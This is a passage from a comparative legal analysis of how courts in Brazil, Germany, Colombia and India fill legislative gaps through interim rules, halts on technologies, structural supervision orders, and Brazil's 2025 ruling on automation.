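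Congress has legislated on related subjects. In August 2025, two months after the ruling, it passed a law on protecting children online. Among other things, the law requires platforms to remove content that violates children's rights when victims or certain authorities notify them, without waiting for a court order. The bill dated from 2022 and probably advanced because a popular video about the sexual exploitation of children had caused a public outcry a few weeks earlier. On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed a bill on competition in digital markets and sent it to the Senate, according to the Câmara dos Deputados in *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. A bill on social media in elections has stalled. The Chamber's president had promised a vote by mid-November, but the working group never met, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Projeto para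 estabelecer regras para redes sociais nas eleições trava na Câmara* (2026).

More than 17 months after the ruling, Congress had still not passed a general replacement for article 19. ARTIGO 19 (2025), a free-expression organisation named after article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, argues that the STF acted as regulator because Congress had not written the rules. The STF has scheduled four more appeals on platform liability for 16 December 2026, and the appellants include Google and Facebook (Mann, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court Sets Dec 16 Tech Case*).

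### Whether an interim rule speeds up the law

Legislators decide whether to pass a law partly by comparing it with what will happen if they don't. Before a ruling, the alternative is usually no rule, which suits anyone who would have to obey one. A court-made rule gives its opponents a reason to want a statute and lets its supporters stop asking for one.

A Brazilian case from 2011 shows how strong the pressure can be. The constitution entitles dismissed workers to a notice period that grows with their length of service, but it left the formula to a law that Congress had not passed in more than 22 years. In June 2011 the STF decided to set the formula itself, then adjourned to work out the details. The justices had suggested several formulas, some expensive for employers. Congress revived a 1989 bill and passed it by October, less than four months after the court's decision.

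In the table below, the time runs from the ruling, except that for German spouses it runs from when the old law lapsed.

| Subject | Interim rule | What the legislature did | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal notice, Brazil | Announced but not yet written | Passed a law | Under 4 months |
| Children born outside marriage, Germany | Due to apply after the end of the term | Passed a law | Under 7 months |
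| Abortion counselling, Germany | Applied within weeks | Passed a law | 2 years and 3 months |
| Equality of spouses, Germany | Applied at once | Passed a law | 4 years and 2 months |
| Workplace harassment, India | Applied at once | Passed a law | 15 years and 8 months |
| Same-sex couples, Colombia | Applied after a deadline | Rejected a bill; the court settled the matter | 4 years and 9 months until the court did so |
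| Public-sector strikes, Brazil | Applied at once | No law by 2022 | 15 years |
| Homophobia, Brazil | Applied at once | No specific law by June 2026 | 7 years |
| Online platforms, Brazil | Applied at once | No general law by early December 2026 | Over 17 months |

The two fastest laws passed while the court's rule was still only a threat. This is weak evidence that a threatened rule works better than one already in force, since both legislatures already had a bill and there are only nine cases. Brazil's tax exemption for deaf drivers is evidence against it, because the STF extended the exemption at once and Congress still legislated on time. The pattern is still plausible, because an uncertain future rule worries everyone, including people who would not mind the rule once it was in force.

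The threat failed in Colombia because most senators did not want any version of the law. By doing nothing, they could leave an unpopular decision to the judges. In Brazil, public employers could accept a strike rule that let them dock pay, so they had little reason to press for a statute. The platform rules have more powerful opponents, but those opponents would need a majority for some other set of rules, and Congress could not find one before the ruling.

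A court that mainly wants a statute might therefore do best to announce a rule but delay its effect. If the court mainly wants to protect people, it should apply the rule at once and accept that the rule may last for decades. Judges could try to achieve both aims by making the interim rule unpleasant enough that legislators will want to replace it, but such a rule would be hard to justify as the minimum the constitution requires, and people would have to live under it if the legislature still did nothing.

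Delay also does more harm when the subject changes quickly. India's committees still made sense after 15 years because workplaces had changed little. Rules written in 2025 for social media may become outdated much sooner, and judges can usually revise them only when somebody brings a suitable case.

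## Stopping a technology until a law exists

A court can also stop an unregulated activity until a statute allows it, which gives companies or officials who want to continue a reason to press for the law. Under a deadline, the activity continues while the legislature debates, so they may gain from delay. An interim rule usually lets the activity continue on the court's terms.

### How a halt works

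German courts have based halts on the essential-matters rule. The argument has four steps:

1. The activity affects basic rights so seriously that parliament must decide whether to allow it.
2. Parliament has passed no statute that does so, or only a defective one.
3. Officials therefore may not carry out the activity or license it.
4. The activity stops, and anyone who wants it must persuade parliament to pass a law.

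People who fear a technology are often numerous but poorly organised, while the companies or police forces that want it have lawyers and contacts in the ministries. Once a court halts the technology, they can use those contacts to help get a law passed. The claimant is also protected if parliament never acts, because the activity stays stopped.

The argument is standard when the state uses the technology, as with the police cameras earlier. A private company, however, may do whatever no law forbids, so it can normally go ahead without a statute. Judges can still stop the company if it needs a licence, because granting one is an exercise of state power, and they can hold that parliament never authorised the official to grant it. If the company needs no licence, they would have to forbid private conduct on the basis of the constitution alone. The courts did not go that far in any of the three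 German cases below.

### The insulin plant in Frankfurt

In the 1980s the chemical company Hoechst planned to make human insulin in Frankfurt with genetically modified bacteria. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* describes a $40 million project in three stages: growing the bacteria, extracting an insulin precursor from them, and converting it into insulin. Officials approved the second stage and then reversed themselves, which Hoechst's chairman, Wolfgang Hilger, called "terrifying" and "ridiculous". Germany's safety guidelines for genetic engineering dated from 1978, but they did not bind private companies.

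After a group of citizens sued, the Hessian Higher Administrative Court in Kassel ordered Hoechst on 6 November 1989 to stop building a gene technology plant. The judges said that "plants using genetic technology may not be constructed and operated" until parliament specifically allowed the technology, the Los Angeles Times reported in *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*. Their reasoning applied to every plant of this kind, although the case concerned only one.

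Hoechst did have a statute to rely on, because the general law on industrial pollution already provided for licences. According to *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik* (Gloede, Bechmann and colleagues, 1993), a study for the German parliament's technology-assessment office, the judges found neither this law nor any other sufficient. They relied mainly on the state's duty to protect life and health, which they put above the freedom to do research and run a business.

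### Why scholars criticised the ruling

The main objection was that the judges had reversed the usual presumption of liberty. In an expert opinion for the same study, the lawyers Wolfgang Graf Vitzthum and Tatjana Geddert-Steinacher argued that the state must justify forbidding someone to exercise a basic right, while the person exercising it needs no justification. They would have weighed the operator's rights against those of the people affected.

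This objection seems right. The duty to protect gives parliament a reason to restrict a dangerous activity, but the Kassel judges treated the absence of a law as a ban. Hoechst therefore bore the consequences of parliament's failure to legislate.

Gloede and colleagues add that the court assessed risk too crudely, without distinguishing enough between technologies. They found that even scientists who distrusted the standard method of risk assessment rarely thought that work in closed systems with the best-studied laboratory strain of *E. coli* was uncontrollable. Those scientists worried much more about releasing modified organisms into the environment. A ruling based on the degree of danger could have treated the two activities differently.

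Gerd Winter and colleagues, who wrote a second expert opinion for the study, defended the ruling because it was radical. They took it to mean that society no longer accepts technical progress automatically and must decide together whether to permit it. That is a serious democratic argument, but it would apply to harmless technologies as well as dangerous ones. By 1993, other courts and most scholars had not adopted the Kassel court's strict position.

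### Whether the ruling produced the Genetic Engineering Act

The Genetic Engineering Act took effect on 1 July 1990, less than eight months after the ruling. According to Vitzthum and Geddert-Steinacher (1990), in *Der Zweck im Gentechnikrecht*, the government sent its bill to the Bundesrat on 11 August 1989, almost three months before the ruling, and the Bundestag received it on 9 November, three days after. These dates contradict the claim in Gill (1995), *Splicing genes, splitting society*, that the government drew up its proposal after the court had ruled.

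The research ministry had already drafted a law in 1978, but the government gave up the plan in 1981. In January 1987 a parliamentary commission called for binding safety rules. The government then set out its thinking on legislation in *Bericht des Bundesministers für Jugend, Familie, Frauen und Gesundheit* (Bundesregierung, 1989).

The ruling probably made parliament hurry. Gloede and colleagues say that such a long and disputed law has rarely passed so quickly, and they count the ruling among the causes. The Bundestag passed the law on 29 March 1990, less than five months after the ruling, and the Bundesrat agreed on 11 May. But parliament had other reasons to act quickly. The European Community was completing two directives on genetic engineering, which it adopted in April. The governing parties also faced a state election in Lower Saxony two days after the Bundesrat vote, and when they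 lost it, they lost their majority in the Bundesrat.

There is some evidence that the halt changed what users of the technology wanted. Industry and scientists at first rejected the commission's call for a statute. According to Gloede and colleagues, they changed their minds because of trouble with licences, the Kassel ruling and the coming European rules. The ruling cannot explain all of this change, since chemical companies were already asking for quick legal clarity in the spring of 1989. Research organisations held out longer because they expected more paperwork and had managed well under the guidelines.

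The resulting law was fairly favourable to the companies. Its first section states that its purposes are to protect people and the environment and to promote genetic engineering. Environmental groups had wanted parliament to delete the promotion clause. Gill explains that officials had to approve a field release within three months if the applicant met the conditions, whereas the nuclear statute left them broad discretion to refuse. The Act did impose strict liability of up to 160 million marks, even for unforeseeable harm. Parliament relaxed some of the controls in 1993 after a campaign by industry and scientists.

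To end a halt, parliament only has to authorise the activity, so opponents who win one may get a statute that makes the technology easier to use than before. They can then challenge the statute's content, but must show that its protections are too weak.

### The 1983 census

The census case concerned the state's own use of a technology, and Parliament had already passed a statute ordering the census for April 1983. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Decision on the constitutionality of the 1983 Census Act* lists what people had to disclose, including their religious affiliation, education, occupation and housing. Many feared what officials could do with the answers once they were on computers. Adatvédelem mindenkinek (2023), a data protection blog, notes that complainants also objected that the answers could be compared with other registers.

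On 13 April 1983, two weeks before the census, the judges suspended it. In the final judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court (1983) recognised a right to informational self-determination, which in principle lets people decide who uses their personal data and how. The judges upheld the census questions but required parliament to add rules on how officials would organise the count. They struck down the provisions that let officials pass on individual answers for administrative purposes.

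The new rules had to keep the answers strictly confidential. Officials had to make the data anonymous as early as possible and guard against anyone reversing this. The Federal Constitutional Court was especially concerned about officials passing data to other authorities while it could still be used to identify people.

Parliament passed a new census act in November 1985, almost 23 months after the judgment, and the count took place in May 1987. The government wanted the census but could manage for a while with estimates based on the 1970 count, so the halt put less pressure on it than a halt would put on a user who could not wait.

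The same judgment affected much more than the census, because officials throughout the state were processing personal data under vague rules or none. Courts generally let them continue for a transitional period. Parliament did not pass a reformed Federal Data Protection Act until December 1990, seven years after the judgment, and it did not fill the main gaps in criminal procedure until 2000. The comparison is imperfect because these reforms were larger and harder than a census act, but the same judgment required them all and the same parliament passed them. Parliament acted fastest where officials could not proceed without a law.

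### Police software in Hesse and Hamburg

Police in Hesse have used hessenDATA, a platform that runs on software from the American company Palantir, since 2017. It links information from separate police databases so that officers can quickly find connections between people, addresses and vehicles. The state's police law allowed this to prevent serious crimes, even before a specific danger had appeared. Hamburg had passed a similar provision.

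GFF, a German civil-rights organisation, and several other groups brought a constitutional complaint against the Hessian law. GFF had also challenged the Hamburg law, with partners including the journalists' union, according to its *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*. The judges decided both cases on 16 February 2023.

In the headnotes to the judgment, published as the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), they held that analysing stored data interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the police process, in addition to the original collection. How serious the interference is depends on three things:

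- how the police obtained the data;
- what kinds of data they include, and how much;
- what methods of analysis the law permits.

If the law allows serious interference, the police may use the software only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only where there is at least an "identifiable danger" (DW, *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'*, 2023). The legislature can allow analysis earlier if it makes the interference milder, for example by excluding data about witnesses and bystanders or forbidding self-learning systems. The legislature must make the main choices itself, and officials must publish the more detailed rules they add.

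The court declared Hamburg's provision void (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2023) but let Hesse's stay in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions. Officers could use it only if they had factual grounds to suspect that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes threatening life, health or the security of the state would follow. They had to justify each use in writing, and they could not include data from phone taps, bugged homes or undercover agents.

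VOI's *German Constitutional Court Says The Use Of Automated Data Analysis By Police* reported that Hamburg's police were not yet using such software, so the immediate halt disrupted nothing. Hesse's police used theirs thousands of times a year. The partial halt let them keep using it for the gravest cases but left the state with a strong reason to legislate. Hesse enacted a new version of its law at the end of June 2023, less than five months after the judgment and three months before the deadline. The new law ties the analysis to different levels of danger and limits the data officers may include.

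The judgment also prompted other states to act. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced that he would seek a legal basis for the state's planned system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). He had good reason to want the statute because he wanted the police to have the software. Bavaria passed the provision in July 2024.

Critics doubt that the new laws protect people well enough. *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* (Bergemann and Kinz, 2026) notes that the judges explained in detail how to make the interference milder, but legislatures have made little use of this. *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* (Botta, 2026) argues more fundamentally that the powers are unconstitutional because the police merge data about suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before they run any search. The laws set no time limit for keeping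 data in the pool and no threshold for adding them.

The Constitutional Court may have to decide some of these questions. Complaints were already pending against two of the laws passed since 2023 when Bäuerle wrote *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026). Politics may also affect the outcome in Hesse, where the Palantir licence is due to expire in 2027 (n-tv, *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus*, 2026).

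### Whether a halt is faster than a deadline

The table compares the three halts with some of the deadline orders described earlier. Each period runs from the ruling to the legislature's final vote, except for the census, Hesse and paternity leave, where it runs to the date of the new law.

| Case | What the court did | Time to a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin plant, Germany | Halted the activity | About 6 months, with a bill already drafted |
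| Census, Germany | Halted the activity | Almost 23 months |
| Police software, Hesse | Restricted the activity and set a deadline | Less than 5 months |
| Climate targets, Germany | Set a deadline | About 3 months |
| Inheritance tax, Germany | Set a deadline | About 22 months |
| Paternity leave, Brazil | Set a deadline | About 27 months |
| Tax compensation, Brazil | Set a deadline | 49 months |

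In Germany, court orders that halted a technology have not clearly led to laws faster than orders that set a deadline. The climate order, which halted nothing, led to the quickest law in the table. Laws followed the German halts sooner than they followed the Brazilian deadlines, but the German parliament also tends to meet deadlines sooner than Brazil's Congress, so the difference may have little to do with the type of order.

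The stronger argument for a halt is that it can protect people even if the legislature fails to act. Brazil still had no law on new municipalities more than 17 years after the first ruling. In Germany, if the Kassel ruling had stood and the Bundestag had never passed a genetic engineering act, the people living near Hoechst's plant would still have had the protection they asked for.

### What a halt costs

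Stopping a technology also stops its benefits. The loss was probably small for insulin, because diabetics could already buy human insulin from other manufacturers. It would have been much larger if Hoechst had been about to produce the only treatment for a fatal disease. But under the Kassel judges' reasoning, the plant was unlawful however much good it might do.

Unlike a police force, a company can also move abroad. It is hard to say how much business Germany lost because of the halt, since companies had other reasons to hesitate. The Los Angeles Times already blamed public opposition and slow licensing on the day of the ruling. Hoechst did not start commercial production of the insulin until 1998, nearly eight years after the Act removed the legal obstacle.

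Gill's figures on field trials also suggest that the missing statute was not the main problem. Officials approved only five trials from 1990 to 1993 and did not approve more than twenty in a year until 1995. Gill attributes the lag partly to public suspicion and weak commercial demand. One group of German researchers moved trials of modified potatoes to Slovenia after opponents destroyed the plants, although German law by then allowed such trials.

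If companies leave the country, a national halt may protect local people from an accident at a plant but do little about dangers that cross borders. The country also loses the chance to supervise the activity.

The most serious harm is to the principle that people may do what no law forbids. Almost every new technology begins without a statute of its own. If judges required one whenever someone could describe a serious risk, inventors would need a parliamentary majority before they could start. A divided parliament could then keep a technology illegal for decades without voting to ban it. That is as hard to defend democratically as leaving a dangerous technology unregulated because parliament is divided.

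Judges can reduce the harm a halt does by letting the most important uses continue, as they did in Hesse, or by setting a date on which the halt ends unless parliament renews it. An expiring halt would put less pressure on the technology's supporters to seek a law, because they could wait for the halt to end, but it would give the technology's opponents a reason to seek one.

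## Supervising government over many years

A new law changes little if officials lack the money, staff or information to carry it out. In 1997 Colombia passed a law to help people driven from their homes by its armed conflict. Five years later, violence was still displacing about 350,000 people a year, aid was irregular, and the council responsible for the policy had become inactive. Judges sometimes respond to such failures by issuing a structural order and supervising compliance for years.

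### How a structural order works

Colombia's Constitutional Court issued such an order for displaced people in *T-025* in January 2004. According to ESCR-Net, a network of human-rights organisations, displaced people had filed thousands of petitions for aid. The Court's press release, *Sentencia T-025 de 2004* (2004), notes that the Court had already given specific orders in 17 judgments since 1997 without ending the violations. Deciding cases one at a time also helped only those who managed to reach a court.

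The judges therefore declared an "unconstitutional state of affairs". In its review of the first ten years of the case, the Corte Constitucional (2014) defines this as a repeated violation of many people's basic rights, caused by structural failings rather than one authority's conduct. Several bodies have to act together to end it. Lack of money was a large part of the problem in 2004. The government had calculated the cost of its policy but had never budgeted enough, and in 2003 it cut the funds for displaced people by 32%.

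The Court left the budget to the national council on displacement, ordering it to calculate the cost, divide it among the national government, local governments and foreign donors, and say where the money would come from. The government issued a national plan in 2005. In 2008, after a year of discussion with officials and civil society, the Court adopted a set of indicators to measure whether displaced people could exercise their rights in practice. It said that a bigger budget or a reorganised agency would not count as success unless people's lives improved.

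The judges check progress at public hearings and working sessions. The Corte Constitucional's *Auto 1291 de 2023* (2023) lists those called to one session on how to collect and discuss the data, including the victims' agency, the planning department, three public watchdogs, an independent monitoring commission and two delegates chosen by victims. After such sessions the Court often issues new orders. In 2008 and 2009, for example, it ordered separate measures for displaced women, children, Indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities, and people with disabilities.

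Deciding when to stop supervising is harder. In 2011 the Court lifted its finding on health care for most displaced people but kept it for ethnic minorities and for the other rights. Supervision continues more than twenty years after the judgment, and in the Corte Constitucional's *Auto 244 de 2025* (2025) the judges were still asking the authorities for information about displaced people.

### What happened to Colombia's displaced people

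The clearest change was in spending. The government spent about 0.5 trillion pesos on displaced people from 1999 to 2002, 2 trillion from 2003 to 2006 and an estimated 4.6 trillion from 2007 to 2010. Inflation explains only a small part of that increase.

Administration improved too. The Court's review, which draws on research by César Rodríguez-Garavito and Diana Rodríguez-Franco, found that the council began meeting again, agencies collected better data, and officials created programmes to fill gaps in the policy. The table of contents of their book's English edition separates direct effects from indirect ones, and material effects from symbolic ones. One symbolic effect was that officials came to treat displacement as a violation of rights rather than a side effect of the war.

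In 2011 Congress passed the Victims' Law, which covers displaced people and other victims of the conflict. The supervision probably helped, because the law adopted ideas the Court had developed in its follow-up orders. But the Court had also been supervising in 2009, when President Álvaro Uribe's government helped defeat an earlier victims' bill. The 2011 law passed after his successor, Juan Manuel Santos, decided to support it.

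Living conditions improved much less. The monitoring commission surveyed displaced households in 2023, and its director, Garay Salamanca, summarises the results in *Persistencia del Estado de Cosas Inconstitucional en el caso del desplazamiento forzado*. About 76% of displaced people were poor. The share of households with decent housing had risen from 10.5% in 2010 to only 15.5%. Leaving out subsidies, 82.9% of displaced people were poor, compared with 62.8% of their neighbours and less than 44% of the urban population as a whole. The commission thought the judgment was useful but called the progress slow and clearly insufficient.

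The survey shows that most of the people the Court was protecting were still in poverty even after it got the government to spend nine times as much. It does not show that the judgment failed, since armed groups kept displacing people throughout and nobody knows how displaced people would have fared without it.

### Colombia's health system

The Court's health judgment, *T-760* of July 2008, had a similar origin. Huge numbers of people were suing for medical care, and more than half of the claims were for services their insurance already covered. The judges combined 22 cases and gave 16 general orders, mainly to the health ministry. They thought the existing health law was adequate and blamed the government for carrying it out badly.

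In 2009 the Court created a special chamber to supervise the orders. It has since issued 69 assessments, and since 2015 it has used a scale with five levels:

1. general non-compliance, where the authorities have taken no measures;
2. low compliance, where the measures are unsuitable or have had little effect;
3. medium compliance, where there are partial results but the problem remains;
4. high compliance, where progress is enough to overcome the failure but the task is unfinished;
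5. full compliance, where the authorities have met the goal and taken steps to stop the failure from recurring.

The Court suspends or ends supervision of an order that reaches one of the top two levels of compliance, and may impose sanctions at the bottom two. This gives officials a clear way out of supervision, but few orders have reached the top two levels. In its general review of December 2025, *Auto 2049 de 2025*, the Corte Constitucional rated two of the 16 orders as fully met and one as highly met. One of the fully met orders required officials to stop using two particular grounds for refusing to reimburse insurers, and the other required insurers to give new members a charter of patients' rights. The highly met order was to clear a backlog of claims from before October 2008. All three are narrow administrative tasks that an official can finish. None of the broad orders on access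 to care, waiting times or funding has reached either level.

The health system did change in larger ways. Restrepo-Zea and Palacios-Romaña (2025), in *Right to health in Colombia*, compare the figures before and after the judgment:

| Measure | 2008 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People with health insurance | 83.3% | 98.9% |
| Government payment per member in the scheme for poorer people, as a share of the payment in the contributory scheme | 56% | 87% |
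| People who did not get health services | 21.5% | 33.9% |
| Of those, people who gave lack of money as the reason | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Health lawsuits per 10,000 insured people | 35.0 | 38.1 |

By July 2012 officials had also given members of both schemes the same benefits. Cost now stops far fewer people from getting care, but the share of people who go without care for any reason has grown, and people sue slightly more often than before. The rise in missed care is stronger evidence of continuing problems than the rise in lawsuits, because a 2015 law widened the right to health and gave patients more to sue over.

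One hospital shows the difference between a court's influence on policy and its influence on patients. Rodríguez-Garavito (2017), in *Beyond Enforcement*, describes an October 2016 hearing in Quibdó, the capital of Colombia's poorest province, where the main hospital was falling apart. He and the health minister both thought the judgment had led to reforms that substantially improved health services, though he spoke at the hearing and so was not a neutral observer. Nine years later, the judges found that many specialists had resigned, the hospital still paid its staff late, and its power supply and water treatment were faulty. But they credited their supervision with keeping at least one hospital of its level open in the province.

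Threats of punishment have sometimes worked. The ministry paid insurers money it owed for 2022 after the Court opened contempt proceedings against the minister, which the Court decided in *Auto 1002 de 2025* (Corte Constitucional, 2025). In December 2025 the Court opened new proceedings, partly because the government was still paying too little for members of the poorer scheme. It had first ordered the government to equalise payments between the schemes in 2012. Five days after the new proceedings opened, the ministry raised the poorer scheme's base payment to 95% of the contributory scheme's in *Resolución número 002605 de 2025* (Ministerio de Salud, 2025). The government then cited the cost of obeying as a reason for taking exceptional powers. The Court ruled in *Sentencia C-075 de 2026* (Corte Constitucional, 2026) that repeatedly failing to obey an old order does not create an emergency.

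### The Amazon order

Colombia's Supreme Court, which is separate from the Constitutional Court, tried a faster approach in April 2018. Twenty-five children and young people had filed a tutela, arguing that deforestation in the Amazon threatened their future through climate change. The judges recognised the Colombian Amazon as having rights of its own. They gave the government four months to produce an action plan against deforestation and five months to agree an "intergenerational pact" with the claimants, scientists and local communities. They also told towns in the region to update their land-use plans.

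The government missed the deadline for the pact, and a year after the ruling the claimants' lawyers reported that it had not carried out the main orders. According to official figures, forest loss in the Colombian Amazon fell from about 144,000 hectares in 2017 to about 98,000 in 2019, then rose to about 113,000 in 2021. It fell to about 44,000 in 2023 and rose sharply in 2024.

The Supreme Court's order probably explains little of the fall in forest loss. Forest loss rose again in 2020 and 2021 while the order was in force, and the steepest fall came when an armed group that controls much of the region told farmers to stop clearing land. The court also left supervision to a lower court in Bogotá instead of creating a special chamber. Its short deadlines put less lasting pressure on the government than the Constitutional Court's repeated assessments.

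### Brazil's prisons

The STF borrowed the Colombian doctrine in ADPF 347, a case that the Socialism and Liberty Party filed in 2015 over prison conditions. That September, in two interim orders, the STF told the federal government to release money it was holding back from the national prison fund and told judges to hold custody hearings, at which an arrested person sees a judge within 24 hours. Judges went on to hold more than a million of these hearings, and Congress wrote them into the code of criminal procedure in 2019.

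The final judgment took until 4 October 2023. The justices unanimously found a systemic violation and required a national plan, followed by plans for each state. The STF approved the national plan, Pena Justa ("Fair Punishment"), in December 2024. The *Pena Justa* fact sheet from the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees Brazil's courts, reports that 5,993 proposals were collected and that the plan has 307 targets with 366 indicators and runs until 2027.

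It is too early to judge the plan, but the prisons had not clearly improved in the eight years before it. According to official figures, there were about 600,000 prisoners shortly before the case began. At the plan's launch, Barroso (2025), in *Lançamento do "Pena Justa"*, said there were more than 670,000 and described the prisons as overcrowded, violent and unable to guarantee a minimum of dignity. The number of targets is also a risk. Colombia's judges have struggled to supervise 16 orders, and a state official who has to report on hundreds of indicators may work on the easiest ones.

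### India's continuing mandamus

Indian judges developed a similar method in corruption cases. In 1991, federal investigators found diaries that appeared to record payments to leading politicians, but did little about them. The journalist Vineet Narain petitioned the Supreme Court in 1993. An ordinary order to investigate would have achieved little, because the investigators answered to the government whose members they were supposed to investigate. The judges instead used continuing mandamus, requiring the investigators to keep reporting to the Court. In this version, the Court stops supervising an investigation once investigators file charges.

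In the final judgment of December 1997, the judges struck down a rule that made investigators get the government's permission before looking into senior officials. They gave the head of the investigating agency a term of at least two years. They also directed that an independent vigilance commission supervise the agency and that the commission have a basis in statute, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's position that no judge can order a legislature to pass a law. Parliament passed the statute in 2003, almost six years later, but also used it to restore the permission rule. The Court struck that rule down again in 2014. The original investigation failed because the courts threw out the main prosecutions for lack of evidence beyond the diaries.

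The right-to-food case produced better results for ordinary people. In April 2001 the People's Union for Civil Liberties told the Supreme Court that people were starving while the government held around 50 million tonnes of grain. That November the Court turned eight existing food programmes into legal entitlements. It gave states six months to start serving a cooked lunch with at least 300 calories and 8 to 12 grams of protein in every public primary school. In 2002 it appointed commissioners to monitor compliance with the orders and report back.

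Many states missed the six-month deadline, but within a few years most were serving the meals. The economist Farzana Afridi compared what pupils in Madhya Pradesh ate on school days and on other days. She found that the meals eliminated the pupils' average protein shortfall and cut their calorie shortfall by almost 30%. This is unusually good evidence that a structural order helped people, because she measured the effect of the meals the judges had ordered. The share of young children in India who were too short for their age also fell, from 48% in 2005–06 to 38% in 2015–16, but incomes and sanitation improved over the same period.

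Parliament passed the National Food Security Act in 2013, which entitled about two thirds of the population to cheap grain and wrote the school meals into law. The ruling Congress party had promised such a law in the 2009 election, so the case was not the only cause. The Court closed the case in 2017, after nearly sixteen years.

### Which results the evidence supports

| Case | Laws and budgets | Administration | Conditions on the ground |
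|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced people, Colombia | Much more money; a new law after seven years | Better coordination and data | Small gains; most displaced people still poor |
| Health, Colombia | Equal benefits; higher payments for poorer members | A new prescribing tool, but poor data on refusals | More people insured, but more going without care |
| Amazon, Colombia | No clear effect | Late and incomplete plans | Less forest loss, probably for other reasons |
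| Prisons, Brazil | Custody hearings written into law | Custody hearings; a national plan | No clear improvement by early 2025 |
| Corruption, India | A law after almost six years | An outside supervisor for investigators | Main prosecutions failed |
| Food, India | Legal entitlements at once; a new law after 12 years | Commissioners; school meals in most states | Better-fed pupils |

There is fairly good evidence that structural orders lead to new laws and larger budgets, though governments often had other reasons to act. The orders have also changed administration in most of these cases, usually where the task was specific. Only the food case offers strong evidence of better conditions, partly because the effect of an order on a whole country is hard to measure without a control group. But in Colombia, the indicators show that the main problems remain.

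These cases are also famous, which is why scholars chose them. Rodríguez-Franco and Rodríguez-Garavito (2021), in *Courts, Strategic Litigation, and Social Change*, study *T-025* as a well-known exemplar. Less famous orders have probably achieved less on average.

### What the better cases had in common

Colombia's Constitutional Court kept monitoring the government's response to its judgments on displacement and health, but did not follow up its 1998 judgment on prisons in the same way. *Beyond the Courtroom* (Rodríguez-Garavito, 2011) compares the three and finds that the prisons judgment had the least effect. In 2013 the Court had to declare a systemic violation in the prisons again.

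Who did the checking also mattered. In the displacement case, an independent commission ran its own surveys in 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2023, so the judges did not have to rely on the government's account. In the health case, the ministry counted the lawsuits itself and changed its method every year from 2022 to 2024, so the results cannot be compared. Even the figures for insurance coverage differ. The judges found a fall to 96.5% by 2023, while Restrepo-Zea and Palacios-Romaña give 98.9%. The judges also found that Colombia still has no systematic indicators of whether people can use their right to health.

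Organised groups outside government also helped. The People's Union for Civil Liberties and its allies could tell the Indian commissioners when a school was not serving meals. Prisoners are in a weaker position because they cannot easily organise, and few politicians want their support.

The clearest sign of failure is an unfunded plan, as in Colombia before 2004. Another is a deadline that is repeatedly postponed. The Rama Judicial's *Principales decisiones* records that by 2005 the Court had already extended deadlines in the displacement case, while money and capacity were still short. In the health case, the judges have been waiting since 2015 for a complete register of the services that insurers refuse. In 2025 the ministry issued rules for the register, but gave itself a 12-month transition that ran past the Court's latest deadline.

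Long supervision can also exhaust a court. In their 2025 review, the health judges complained that officials sent them large amounts of imprecise information and kept disobeying orders even under threat of contempt. Restrepo-Zea and Palacios-Romaña found that the Court's ratings in 2024 were similar to those in 2015 and 2018. If officials learn that a bad rating usually leads only to another bad rating, they stop feeling pressure from the ratings.

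### Whether the method suits a fast-changing technology

One advantage of keeping a technology case open is that judges can revise their orders without waiting for a new claimant. The judges in Colombia's health case did this when they changed an order about equal benefits for children into one about whether the government pays insurers enough.

In practice, supervision has been slow. The displacement indicators took four years, and the register of refused services is still unfinished after ten years. Late indicators are still useful for displacement and hunger, which last for decades. But AI products change every few months, and indicators agreed after four years might measure risks that no longer matter.

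The method also works best when a programme already exists. Colombia had a displacement law and a health law, and India had eight food programmes that the judges could make binding. A regulatory gap usually means there is no programme, budget or agency to supervise. Judges would first have to design the system, the task they are least suited to. They would also depend on private companies for information. In these cases, ministries held most of the data and still supplied it badly.

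A structural order is therefore a poor way to fill a gap in technology law, but it could help after a legislature has passed a statute. Judges could check whether the government has appointed a regulator, funded it and made it publish the reports the statute requires. Those are narrow tasks, like the few that Colombia's health officials finished.

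## Brazil's 2025 order on automation

On 9 October 2025 the STF unanimously held that Congress had violated the constitution by never passing a law to protect workers from automation. The court gave Congress 24 months to pass one. The constitutional clause it applied dates from 1988, but the justices spent much of their debate on AI.

### The claim and the defence

Article 7, XXVII of the constitution gives workers "protection on account of automation, as established by law". According to the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73* (2025), the Prosecutor-General argued that the clause is meant to limit unemployment as machines replace people, and to protect the health and safety of those who still work alongside them. He cited a 2017 estimate that Brazil could lose up to half its jobs to automation, and said the Covid-19 pandemic had made things worse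 because companies automated to keep producing while their staff stayed apart. He also invoked the ban on insufficient protection, but he asked only for a declaration and a reasonable deadline.

Both houses of Congress answered that bills were pending. The Chamber of Deputies listed fifteen, the oldest from 1988, and argued that Congress cannot be in default once it has started work on a law. The Senate added that automation is hard to regulate because it affects many occupations and changes quickly. The Attorney General agreed that there was no default and argued that the STF could not set Congress a deadline without violating the separation of powers.

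The STF had heard these arguments in earlier omission cases and rejected them. The list of bills probably helped the claimant, since fifteen attempts over three decades show that Congress knew about the duty and repeatedly failed to fulfill it. Justice Flávio Dino wrote that where the constitution demands a law, Congress can decide how to legislate but not whether to do so. He accepted that the subject was difficult and uncertain, but thought this made a law more urgent, because workers are the weaker party and the lack of one leaves them more exposed.

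Justice Cármen Lúcia told Justice Luís Roberto Barroso that they had taken part in a debate on this clause in 1993 or 1994. The guest was Fernando Henrique Cardoso, later president, who had introduced a bill on automation in the Senate in 1990. Barroso replied that he did not remember the event but trusted her memory.

### Whether to set a deadline

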